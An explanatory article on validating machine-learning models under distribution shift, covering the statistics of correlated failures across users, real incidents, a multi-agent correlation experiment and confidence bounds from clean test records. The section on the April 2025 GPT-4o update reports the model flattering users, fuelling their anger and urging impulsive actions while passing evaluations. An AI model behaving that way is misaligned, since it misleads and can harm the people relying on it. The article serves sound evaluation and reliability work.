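# Validating machine-learning models under distribution shift when their failures are correlated across users

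## Validation and the assumption that use resembles testing

Validating a machine-learning model means gathering evidence that it does what its users intend in the conditions where they will use it. Developers usually do this by running the model on examples whose correct answers they already know and counting the errors. That count predicts errors in later use only to the extent that later use resembles the test. Often it doesn't, for example because a hospital buys a scanner from another manufacturer or a recession changes who applies for loans. Researchers call a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use a distribution shift. Such a shift matters more when many users rely on the same model, because one unfamiliar condition, or one faulty update by the developer, can then cause errors for all of them at once. A user here is a person or organisation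 that relies on the model's output, such as a bank, rather than someone the model makes a decision about, such as a loan applicant.

### How a held-out test works

A learned model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the parameters by adjusting them step by step until the function's outputs agree with a large collection of examples. In the simplest setting, each example pairs an input x with a label y, the answer the model should give. The input might be an X-ray labeled fracture or no fracture, a loan application labeled repaid or defaulted, or an email labeled spam or not spam. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, start from much the same procedure, with a stretch of text as the input and the next word as the label.

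A model can match its training examples perfectly by memorising them and still do badly on new ones, so developers hold some examples back for testing. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes the whole field as resting on this one trick. Developers split the data in two, do anything they like with the training part, and rank the finished models on the test part.

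A model's test error is the fraction of held-out examples it gets wrong. Users care about its population error, the fraction it would get wrong over the entire stream of cases from which those examples came. Statisticians describe that stream by a probability distribution, P(x, y), which gives the probability of each pairing of input x and label y. If the n test examples are independent draws from P(x, y), the test error estimates the population error with a standard deviation of at most 0.5/√n. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) therefore recommends roughly 2,500 examples for a standard deviation of one percentage point. Halving that standard deviation takes four times as many examples.

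Evaluators who want a guarantee can use an inequality due to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding. In the form that *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) gives, the population error lies, with probability at least 1 − δ, below

test error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With 2,500 examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the added margin is about 2.4 percentage points. Neither formula depends on the model's parameter count or anything else about its internals, so held-out testing works even for systems that nobody understands in detail.

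The guarantee holds only if developers finalize the model before the test results can influence it and draw the test examples independently, from the same distribution as the inputs that users will later supply.

The first of these is hard to satisfy in practice. Hardt and Recht (2021), in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, point out that popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations, and that a model built with knowledge of earlier scores is no longer independent of the test data. Models that train on text from the web may also have seen the test questions themselves. One remedy is to test models on data their developers cannot see. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme to do this in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

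Secrecy keeps a test's questions new to the models, but it does not make the test resemble use. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of a February 2026 report, distinguishes accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark (a standard public test) from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and warns that evaluators often fail to specify which one they are reporting. A user's own questions may belong to neither group. Hardt's essay notes that in image recognition, the ranking of models on one dataset largely carried over to others, but their accuracies did not, even when the datasets were similar. A test can therefore identify the better of two models and still give the wrong failure rate for either one, which is the figure that matters to users who have to plan around failures.

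### Three kinds of distribution shift

The population error is the model's probability of being wrong on each possible input, averaged over all inputs and weighted by how often each occurs. It depends on two things outside the model: P(x), the frequency of each input, and P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. A change in either can change the error even if the model's parameters stay the same.

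The standard names for the kinds of distribution shift come from the two ways to factor the joint distribution, P(x, y) = P(y|x)P(x) = P(x|y)P(y). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that estimates what students know, summarizes them.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the input variables, or covariates, P(x), while the distribution of labels given those inputs, P(y|x), stays fixed. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. A cartoon cat is still labeled a cat, but the training data contained no cartoons.

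Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays fixed. Disease is the usual example: influenza becomes more common in winter but causes the same symptoms. Suppose that 80% of a clinic's influenza patients cough and 10% of its other patients do. If 5% of all patients have influenza, a patient with a cough has about a 30% chance of having it. If the share of patients with influenza rises to 30%, that chance rises to about 77%, and a model trained at the lower share will miss many cases. Label shift usually changes P(x) and P(y|x) too. Here, coughs become more common, and a patient with a cough is more likely to have influenza.

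Concept shift is a change in P(y|x). In the simplest case P(x) is unchanged, so the inputs look the same but the right answer is different. For example, names for soft drinks vary across the United States, so a customer who asks for a "coke" may want a cola in one state and any fizzy drink in another.

An operator can look for covariate shift without knowing any correct answers, because the inputs themselves change. Concept shift may occur without any change in the inputs. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the extreme case, in which all cats become "dogs" overnight and all dogs become "cats". The images are the same as before, so no method that examines only images could detect the shift, yet the model is now wrong wherever it used to be right. The textbook concludes that learning a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption about how the distributions before and after the shift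 relate. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a difference in distribution does not by itself establish that a system fails, because failure depends on which features changed and how robust the system is to those changes.

The kind of distribution shift is seldom obvious in real cases. The textbook describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Samples from healthy older men were hard to get, so the company used blood from university students as the healthy group. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption, without detecting the disease. It would also have scored well on held-out samples from the same collection. But the intended patients were all older men, whether sick or healthy, so a classifier that relied on those differences between the groups could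 have failed in use.

Sometimes using the model causes the shift. If a lender's model associates Oxford shoes with higher repayment rates than sneakers, and the lender approves loans on that basis, applicants will switch to Oxfords and shoes will no longer predict repayment.

### The same model with two error rates

A change in the mix of inputs can raise a model's error rate even if its accuracy on each type of input stays the same. Suppose a camera system that detects pedestrians errs on 1% of daytime images and 20% of night images. If 90% of the test images are daytime and the rest are night, the measured error rate is 2.9%. For a customer whose images are half daytime and half night, the error rate is 10.5%.

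| Input type | Error rate | Share of test | Contribution to test error | Share of use | Contribution to error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (day) | 1% | 90% | 0.9 points | 50% | 0.5 points |
| B (night) | 20% | 10% | 2.0 points | 50% | 10.0 points |
| All | | 100% | 2.9% | 100% | 10.5% |

The error more than triples even though the model is unchanged. This is the mildest form of covariate shift, because the test included every kind of night image that appears in use and only the proportions differ.

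With 2,500 images, the standard deviation of the test error is about a third of a percentage point, so the 10.5% error rate in use is more than twenty standard deviations above the 2.9% test error. A test with a million images from the same distribution would have measured the test error more precisely, but the result would have been about as far from the error rate in use. The margins of error reported with test scores account only for random sampling from the test distribution.

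A customer who knew the two separate rates and the local share of night images could have calculated the 10.5% in advance. This is the simplest case of reweighting test data, and it can't be done with only the single figure of 2.9%. Even the separate rates would not help with a type C, such as images in snow, that the test left out.

### Validation, verification and the definition of a failure

Engineers distinguish validation from verification. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* defines verification as proof that a product complies with its written "shall" requirements. Validation shows that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment, and NASA's engineers test for this under realistic or simulated conditions, with typical users in mind. The pedestrian detector can pass verification and still fail validation. If the contract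 reads "the system shall classify at least 97% of the test images correctly", a system with 2.9% error on those images passes verification, even though it misclassifies more than one image in ten at the customer's site.

The vocabulary is not settled for AI. Machine-learning practitioners also use "validation set" to mean examples for comparing versions of a model during development, which differs from the engineer's sense of validation. In its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST was still asking the public in August 2026 how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

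Written requirements can fail to capture what people want. Hollander (2025), an engineer at Foretellix, which sells testing tools for autonomous vehicles, calls this a "spec bug" and suspects that it is the biggest killer in AI-based autonomy. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement, but learned models are prone to the problem because developers use learning largely for tasks whose rules they cannot fully write down, such as recognising pedestrians.

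A failure is an output that departs from intended behaviour, so evaluators cannot count failures until they have defined that behaviour. Kaur (2026) makes this point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* about tests that try to draw harmful answers out of language models. The scoring rule determines which answers count as failures, and therefore the failure rate. A stricter judge who also flags borderline answers will report a higher rate for the same model. If evaluators choose the rule after seeing the outputs, they can get almost any rate they like.

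In a medical trial by Bean and colleagues, language models identified the condition in physician-written cases 95% of the time. Members of the public who consulted the models in conversation identified it only 34% of the time, no better than people without a model. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) break down this gap in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*. Replacing the physicians' wording with patients' wording lowered the models' accuracy to 83%, and moving from a single question to a conversation lowered it to 64%. Those 31 points are distribution shift, since the models received different inputs from those in the test. Raman and colleagues attribute the remaining 30 points to what happens between the model's answer and the person's decision. These count as failures of the model if its job is to leave the patient with the right conclusion,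 but not if its job is only to name the condition. Raman and colleagues caution that the numbers may not carry over to other settings, and the split between wording and conversation depends on which change is made first.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examined 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering and found that systems with strong benchmark results were often not reliably useful in practice. Because it covers only documented cases, it cannot show how common this pattern is among all deployments.

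### Where the concern came from

Statisticians studied this problem before it was closely associated with AI. In 2000 Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed models whose inputs at prediction time follow a different distribution from their training inputs. If the model is flexible enough to express the true relationship, ordinary fitting still finds it, given enough data. If the model is too simple, the best fit depends on where the inputs lie. A straight line fitted to curved data, for instance, will follow whichever stretch of the curve supplied most of the points. Shimodaira proposed giving more weight to training examples that resemble the inputs expected at prediction time.

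*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) brought the question of whether use resembles testing into the study of AI accidents. It considers a model that developers train on one distribution, p₀, and deploy on another, p*, with plenty of labelled data from the first and little or none from the second. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones, and often assigns high confidence to its wrong transcriptions, so nobody thinks to check them. Amodei and colleagues therefore wanted the model to perform well on p* often, and wanted a signal when it performed badly. They also objected to the assumption behind most corrections, that P(y|x) stays fixed, as very strong and untestable, because testing it requires labels from p* that the developers do not have.

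That formulation has one model and one deployment distribution, and like test reports generally, it does not specify how many people rely on the model at the same moment. Suppose that 1,000 clinics each send one case an hour to a model with a 2.9% error rate. The model could give about 29 wrong answers every hour, scattered over different clinics, or it could be right for every clinic in most hours and wrong for all 1,000 at once in 2.9% of them. Most readers will picture the scattered errors, but inferring them from the error rate requires a second assumption, that failures are independent across users. Most test reports make this assumption without stating it.

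## What it means for users' failures to be correlated

The 1,000 clinics average 29 wrong answers an hour whether or not their errors coincide, but coinciding errors change how far a single hour can stray from that average. To calculate how far, a planner needs the error rate and one other number, the failure correlation ρ.

Give each user an indicator that equals 1 if the model fails that user in a given period and 0 if it does not, and suppose that every user has the same failure probability p. The failure correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two users' indicators, which works out as

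ρ = [P(both fail) − p²] / [p(1 − p)].

If two users each fail with probability p and their failures are independent, both fail with probability p², and the correlation ρ between their failures is 0. If neither ever fails without the other, both fail with probability p, and ρ is 1.

### From pairs of users to the total

Let S be the number of users, out of n, whom the model fails in one period. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. Each indicator has variance p(1−p), each pair has covariance ρp(1−p), and n users form n(n−1) ordered pairs. Therefore

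Var(S) = np(1−p) + n(n−1)ρp(1−p) = np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)ρ].

The part before the bracket is the variance for independent users, and correlation multiplies it by the factor in the bracket. For the clinics with scattered errors, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is about 5, so there are between 13 and 45 wrong answers in almost every hour. For clinics that all fail together, ρ is 1 and the standard deviation is about 168. If some users have higher failure rates than others, or some pairs are more closely linked, the variances and covariances still add up in the same way, but no single p and ρ describe the whole group.

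The formula doesn't explain why two users who have never met should fail together. Lenders have a standard explanation for the same pattern among borrowers, many of whom default at once in a recession. *Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022) sets it out as a mixture model. In each period a probability Q takes some random value, the same for everyone, and each borrower then defaults or doesn't, independently of the others, with probability Q. The average of Q is p, and the chance that two particular borrowers both default is the average of Q². Putting these into the definition gives

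ρ = (E[Q²] − p²) / [p(1 − p)] = Var(Q) / [p(1 − p)].

In this model, users' failures are correlated only because their shared risk, Q, varies from one period to the next. Someone who knew the value of Q for a period would see independent failures within it, but anyone who must plan without knowing Q has to treat the failures as correlated.

Nuclear engineers make a similar distinction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines common cause failures as multiple component failures that result from shared root causes. In practice, its guidance applies the term to dependencies whose mechanism engineers have not already included in their model of the plant.

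Adding more users does not dilute a shared risk. *Asset correlation estimation for inhomogeneous exposure pools* (2017) gives the variance of the default rate, S/n, which with p for the default probability is

Var(S/n) = p(1−p)[ρ + (1−ρ)/n].

As the pool grows, the term with n in it shrinks, but the other term, which equals Var(Q) in the mixture model, remains. So a lender with ten million borrowers is as exposed to a recession, per borrower, as one with ten thousand.

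### One bad day in 10,000

Suppose a million people use a model that fails each of them on a given day with probability 0.001. The expected number of failures is 1,000 a day. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 32.

Now suppose that on one day in 10,000, a common cause adds five percentage points to everyone's risk. For the average to stay at 0.001, the risk on other days must be 0.000995. The variance of Q is then 0.0001 × 0.9999 × 0.05², or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. Dividing by p(1−p), which is 0.000999, gives a ρ of only about 0.00025. Even this small correlation makes the bracket in the variance formula about 251 and raises the standard deviation of the daily count from 32 to about 501.

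A correlation of 0.00025 between users' failures makes little difference for any two users. If the model fails one of them, the probability that it fails the other rises from 0.1% to about 0.125%. But a million users form about 500 billion pairs, and every pair's covariance contributes to the variance of the total number of failures.

| Users | Expected failures per day | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation with ρ ≈ 0.00025 |
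|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.316 | 0.320 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 501 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 316 | about 50,000 |

A correlation of this size matters to a developer with 100 million users, but a firm with 100 employees using the model can ignore it. An individual user's chance of failure is 0.1% whether or not failures are correlated, so the correlation matters to them mainly if they would need help after a failure from people who depend on the same model.

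The standard deviation of 501 also describes the daily number of failures poorly. On 9,999 days out of 10,000, about 995 users have a failure, and on the remaining day about 51,000 do. Days with 1,500 failures practically never occur, although a bell curve with that standard deviation would produce them regularly.

A second service could have a bad day once in 100 days that adds only half a percentage point to its failure rate, with a lower base rate that keeps the average at 0.001. Its ρ would again be about 0.00025, and the standard deviation of its daily failure count would be about 498. But it would have roughly 6,000 failures on three or four days a year, which a support desk could hire staff to handle, whereas the original service has 51,000 failures about once in 27 years. So p and ρ together determine the variance of the daily count but not the size of the worst day. The average failure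 rate is even less informative, since it is 0.1% for both of these services and for the one with independent failures.

### Where a common cause comes from

Users' failures can have a common cause even when nothing has changed. Many users send similar inputs, and a model that has learned a wrong answer will give it to all of them. If thousands of taxpayers ask about the same deduction and the model has the rule wrong, it misleads them all. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, which weakens the correlation but does not eliminate it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in teams of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. Agents built on one model can fail simultaneously on the same inputs, so a second agent may be a weak backup for the first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*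 (2026) states that a small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and that a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it.

A single event can change many inputs, or the right answers to them. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo's driverless taxis facing dark traffic lights across the city. In January 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours after the raid, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it, and ChatGPT denied that it had happened. This is a concept shift, because the correct answer had changed overnight for everyone who might ask. *Wired* attributed the error to the model's training data, which ended in September 2024.

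CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, disputes that explanation. Two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly, so the article attributes the earlier failure to inconsistent decisions about when to search. The comparison is inconclusive because news coverage also grew over those two days. If the article is right, two people who asked in the same hour could have received opposite answers. The event would then have raised the failure probability for everyone who asked without raising it to 1, much as Q does in the mixture model.

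Developers can create a common cause of failure by updating a model or the software around it. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant. A system prompt is standing text that the model receives with every user's request. The instruction limited the text between the model's actions to 25 words. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that broader tests later found a 3% drop in quality, and that Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The models' parameters had not changed, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

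That line affected three different models, so a customer who divided work among them would still have been exposed to the same fault in all three. It was also the last of three faulty changes that Anthropic made to Claude Code in March and April. Each change reached a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, and Anthropic wrote that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. At first, neither its staff's use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problem. It can therefore be hard to recognise that failures share a cause, even for the company that introduced it.

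A fault can also lie in the machines that run the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error that began on 5 August 2025 and sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. The error at first affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too, and failures therefore also clustered within individual users.

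The misrouted share was very different for customers who reached the same model through other companies, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A separate misconfiguration in the same weeks occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and it affected Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Because a serving fault may largely spare some users of a model, or affect users of several models alike, anyone who estimates ρ from the model's name alone will miss both effects.

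These faults affected only part of the traffic, while the worked example raised every user's risk equally. That simplification matters little here. If the bad day added 50 percentage points to the risk of a fixed tenth of the users and nothing to the rest, it would still cause about 50,000 extra failures, and the standard deviation of the daily count would again be close to 500.

### Cascades, and one person whom many models fail

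A positive ρ can come from a cascade, in which one failure causes the next, as well as from a common cause. Suppose an agent misreads an invoice and passes the wrong total to a second agent, which pays it. The variance formula still applies, because it uses only the probability that both agents fail. To find out why they failed, an investigator has to intervene by correcting the total and running the payment again. If the second agent now pays the right amount, the case was a cascade. If it makes the same mistake even with the correct total, the two agents share a weakness.

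Failures that spread between systems need different remedies from failures that share a cause. A check on the total before payment can stop a cascade, but that kind of check can't help two clinics that have never exchanged a message and rely on the same faulty model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* makes this distinction between agents that influence one another during their interaction and agents whose weakness comes from the system's specification. Real incidents can involve both kinds of failure, as when a bad update corrupts records that other systems then use.

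Failures can also accumulate on one person over time instead of spreading across users in one period. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions the worry that a worker could be rejected for every job they apply for because all the employers use the same algorithm. An unusual CV might cause this over several months, even if the number of employers who receive a wrong answer is normal every day. S cannot be used to detect this pattern because it counts only the users a model fails in a given period. By contrast, an update that misjudged 5% of all applications for one day would fail many employers at once, but an applicant who had applied to only one of them would be rejected only once.

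### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

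OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The update did well in offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and general chat. It also did well in A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of real users and compare their ratings and usage with those of other users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results and decided to launch the update.

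OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the harm in combination. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the company believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

Whether a flattering answer counts as a failure depends on the criterion. If the intended behaviour is whatever users rate highly, the update was an improvement, because the users in the A/B test liked the new version. But OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, so by that criterion the flattering answers were failures.

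By the Model Spec's criterion, the failures also had a common cause, because one update raised the risk for everyone within about a day. The increase would not have been equal, because flattery could do more harm to someone looking for support for a reckless decision than to someone who wanted a unit conversion. Nobody can calculate ρ for the incident, because OpenAI did not publish how often either version gave sycophantic answers. If the update caused one additional harmful conversation for every thousand weekly users, it caused half a million. A staged release would have exposed fewer people by the Sunday when OpenAI recognised the problem.

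Users were connected indirectly, because ratings from some of them had helped train the model that all of them received. The failures were not a cascade, though, since a flattering answer to one user did not cause a flattering answer to another.

It is harder to say whether this was distribution shift. The update itself was not, in the strict sense. People presumably asked much the same questions on 26 April as on 23 April, and the correct answers under the Model Spec had not changed. In the notation of the previous section, P(x) and P(y|x) stayed the same while the model's parameters changed. Monitoring only the inputs would therefore have detected nothing.

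Distribution shift may explain why OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the problem, but it cannot explain why the A/B test did. OpenAI wrote that its offline evaluations were not broad or deep enough, and that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of even a year earlier. That would be a covariate shift between the test questions and the questions people were asking in 2025. The A/B test, however, took its inputs from actual users at the time, so they should have resembled later use closely. It still gave a favourable result because it measured whether people liked the answers, and they did. With more participants, it would have measured the same wrong quantity more precisely.

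The incident therefore involved a harmful change to the model, offline tests that probably covered too few of the relevant conversations, and a live test that used the wrong measure of success. Only the gap in the offline tests is distribution shift. Validation evidence applies only to the version of the model that was tested, so however well the previous GPT-4o had met its users' needs, its record was no longer evidence about the system they had on 25 April.

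### Two copies of one model on the same task

Incidents like this one show that failures can share a cause, but they rarely come with the counts needed to estimate ρ. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) obtained such counts by experiment in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. They built pairs of agents, gave each pair thousands of small business tasks, which they call missions, and varied how much the two agents had in common.

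The missions came from six generators covering retail and finance. Agents had to do tasks such as totaling an order, applying a refund policy or screening a transaction against a watchlist. Ordinary code checked whether each agent had met every hard requirement, so no language model influenced the scores. The team committed its hypotheses, sample sizes and analysis to its code repository before generating the main results.

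In the main test, the first agent handed its output to the second. The first agent was always Mistral's mistral-small-24b. The second was another instance of that model, Mistral's smaller ministral-8b, or Google's gemma-3-12b-it. Each pairing ran 6,000 missions.

When both agents were instances of mistral-small-24b, the first failed 39.4% of the missions and the second failed 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Of the 2,418 missions on which at least one agent failed, both failed on 2,177 (90.0%). The correlation between their failure indicators was 0.92.

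| Second agent | Its failure rate | Missions on which both failed, as a share of those on which either did | ρ between the two agents | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-small-24b (same model) | 37.2% | 90.0% | 0.92 | about 780 |
| ministral-8b (same vendor) | 50.8% | 73.6% | 0.75 | about 130 |
| gemma-3-12b-it (other vendor) | 36.9% | 79.4% | 0.82 | about 110 |

Using a different model for the second agent weakened the association, but most of it remained. The effect of also changing the vendor is less clear. The two Mistral models had a lower overlap and a lower ρ than the Mistral and Google models, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute this to ministral-8b's high failure rate. It failed alone on 757 missions, and each such failure lowers the overlap regardless of how the two agents' weaknesses are related.

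The odds ratio is less sensitive to such differences. It divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. By that measure, the vendor made no statistically significant difference in the main test, and in the team's other arrangements the measures disagreed or showed no clear difference. The researchers had registered a prediction that correlation would fall again with a change of vendor, and they reported that it did not hold. They disclose that they chose to rely on the odds ratio only after seeing the reversal. The registered statistic also shows the drop from the same model to another vendor's model.

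The experiment included only one alternative model from each vendor, so it provides little evidence about vendors in general. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) also found that a shared provider did not predict correlation, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that errors were more correlated among models from the same company.

The first agent passed its work to the second, so some of the 90% could come from cascading errors. The researchers therefore ran smaller tests in which the agents received the mission separately and never saw each other's output. In one, with three agents and a majority vote, two instances of mistral-small-24b both failed on about 83% of the missions that at least one of them failed. A handoff cannot explain that figure, but it may explain part of the difference between 83% and 90%. The researchers do not claim to have separated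 the two mechanisms.

The three-agent test also included a control pair: two agents ran mistral-small-24b throughout, and the team changed only the third agent's model. If something else had varied between the runs, such as the mix of tasks or the provider's servers, the association between the two unchanged agents should have changed too. It did not change significantly in any of fifteen comparisons.

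A substitute model differs from the original in both ability and training, and the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of the two. The researchers suggest testing a pair of different models with equal failure rates, but did not do so. They also used mid-sized models that failed more than a third of the time. In a smaller test with a much stronger model, grok-4.5, in the first position, that agent failed only 33 of 1,901 missions, but the second agent failed on all 33. This test again used a handoff, so the second agent may have inherited the first agent's errors.

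The correlation of 0.92 should not go into the variance formula for a million users, because both agents worked on the same mission each time, which is the extreme case of users sending similar inputs. Some missions are harder than others for almost any model, and that alone makes failures coincide, as the correlation of 0.82 between the Mistral and Google models suggests. Users who send unrelated questions on the same day share the model but not the difficulty of the task, and their ρ could be thousands of times smaller, as in the example of the bad day. The experiment applies more directly to an operator who runs a second copy of a model to check the first. An operator who assumed that the copies failed independently would have expected both to fail on about one mission in seven, but both failed on more than one in three.

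## How much a clean test record proves when failures share a cause

The agents in that experiment failed often enough for the researchers to measure how their failures coincided. Many products fail so rarely that testers see no failures. After n trials without a failure, testers usually conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

### The rule of three

If a model fails each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials, it passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper bound

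p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A model with a higher failure rate than this would have less than a 5% chance of producing a clean record. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the resulting requirements: 29 clean trials for a bound of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand as the seminal discussion of the problem.

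The bound is useful when the failure rate of concern is fairly high. A model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts would pass a 520-prompt test only about 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. But Kaur calculates that a model with a 0.1% rate would pass the same test 59% of the time.

The argument has three premises: the trials are independent, they come from the same distribution as later use, and the testers notice every failure.

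If the test inputs and users' inputs have different distributions, the bound applies only to the test distribution. A model's failures could all occur on inputs that testers almost never tried and users send constantly, so without an assumption linking the two distributions, a clean record puts no limit on the failure rate in use. Kaur scored how similar in meaning two popular sets of harmful test prompts were to 9,089 real chatbot queries. The test prompts' average similarity was 0.19 to one another but only 0.055 to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, though, so the test prompts may still resemble those of attackers.

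If a grader notices only a fraction d of failures, and its misses are random, the bound rises to about 3/(dn). Catching 60% of failures, for example, raises a bound of 0.1% to 0.17%. If the grader never recognises some kind of failure, no number of trials can bound the rate of that kind. OpenAI's good test results before the GPT-4o update therefore put no upper bound on how often the model flattered people.

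### Clustered trials

Trials often come in groups whose results tend to agree. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns against treating pages from one bank statement, or invoices on one supplier's template, as independent trials. A system that misreads one invoice from a supplier will probably misread the next.

The bracket in the variance formula for users' failures applies to such trials too. Survey statisticians call it the design effect. For n trials in clusters of m, with correlation ρ between two trials in the same cluster, the effective sample size is

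n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 trials a day for 100 days, and the correlation between trials on the same day is 0.01. The design effect is 1 + 9,999 × 0.01, or about 101, so the million trials provide about as much information as 9,900 independent ones. Running more trials each day would hardly help, because the effective sample size over 100 days cannot exceed 100/0.01, or 10,000.

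Putting 9,900 into the rule of three raises the upper bound from 0.0003% to about 0.03%. This is an approximation, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, and the chance of seeing no failures depends on more than the variance.

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.03% and the within-day correlation is 0.01. Both figures would be right if about 3% of days had a failure risk of about 1% and the other days had none. A 100-day test would then be clean about 5% of the time, as the corrected bound implies. Both figures would also be right if the daily risk followed a beta distribution, a common choice for modelling an uncertain probability. About 13% of days would then have at least one failure, and the chance of 100 clean days would be about one in a million.

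*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) proves the general result that two models can have the same average and the same correlation between every pair of trials, yet different chances that an event never occurs, even in an endless series of trials. Kaur therefore advises against putting the effective sample size into an exact confidence interval, and recommends a method that models the clustering directly, such as one based on the beta distribution. In this example, the beta method would give an upper bound of about 0.007%, less than a quarter of the bound from the effective sample size. The smaller bound is better only if risk does follow a beta distribution, which is hard to check from a record with no failures. The developer also can't estimate ρ from such a record, and has to get it from another source, such as the failures of an earlier version.

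The effective sample size also depends on which quantity the analyst is estimating. In *The Exceedance Design Effect*, Noonan (2026) studied how precisely a sample estimates percentiles. In a collection of documents, the same 1,000 rows gave as much information as about 217 independent observations for the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile.

### Clustered standard errors for language models

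When a test does produce failures, the analyst can estimate the effect of clustering from the results. A standard error is the estimated standard deviation of a test score, and the usual formula for it assumes independent questions. To get the clustered version, the analyst multiplies the two deviations from the average score for every pair of questions in the same group, sums these products, divides by the square of the number of questions, and adds the result to the usual squared standard error. If the model tends to get questions in a group right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

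Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied this method to Anthropic's models. Accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with several questions on each passage, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on RACE-H, another reading test. On MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. The MGSM increase implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of a question, so the 2,500 items gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

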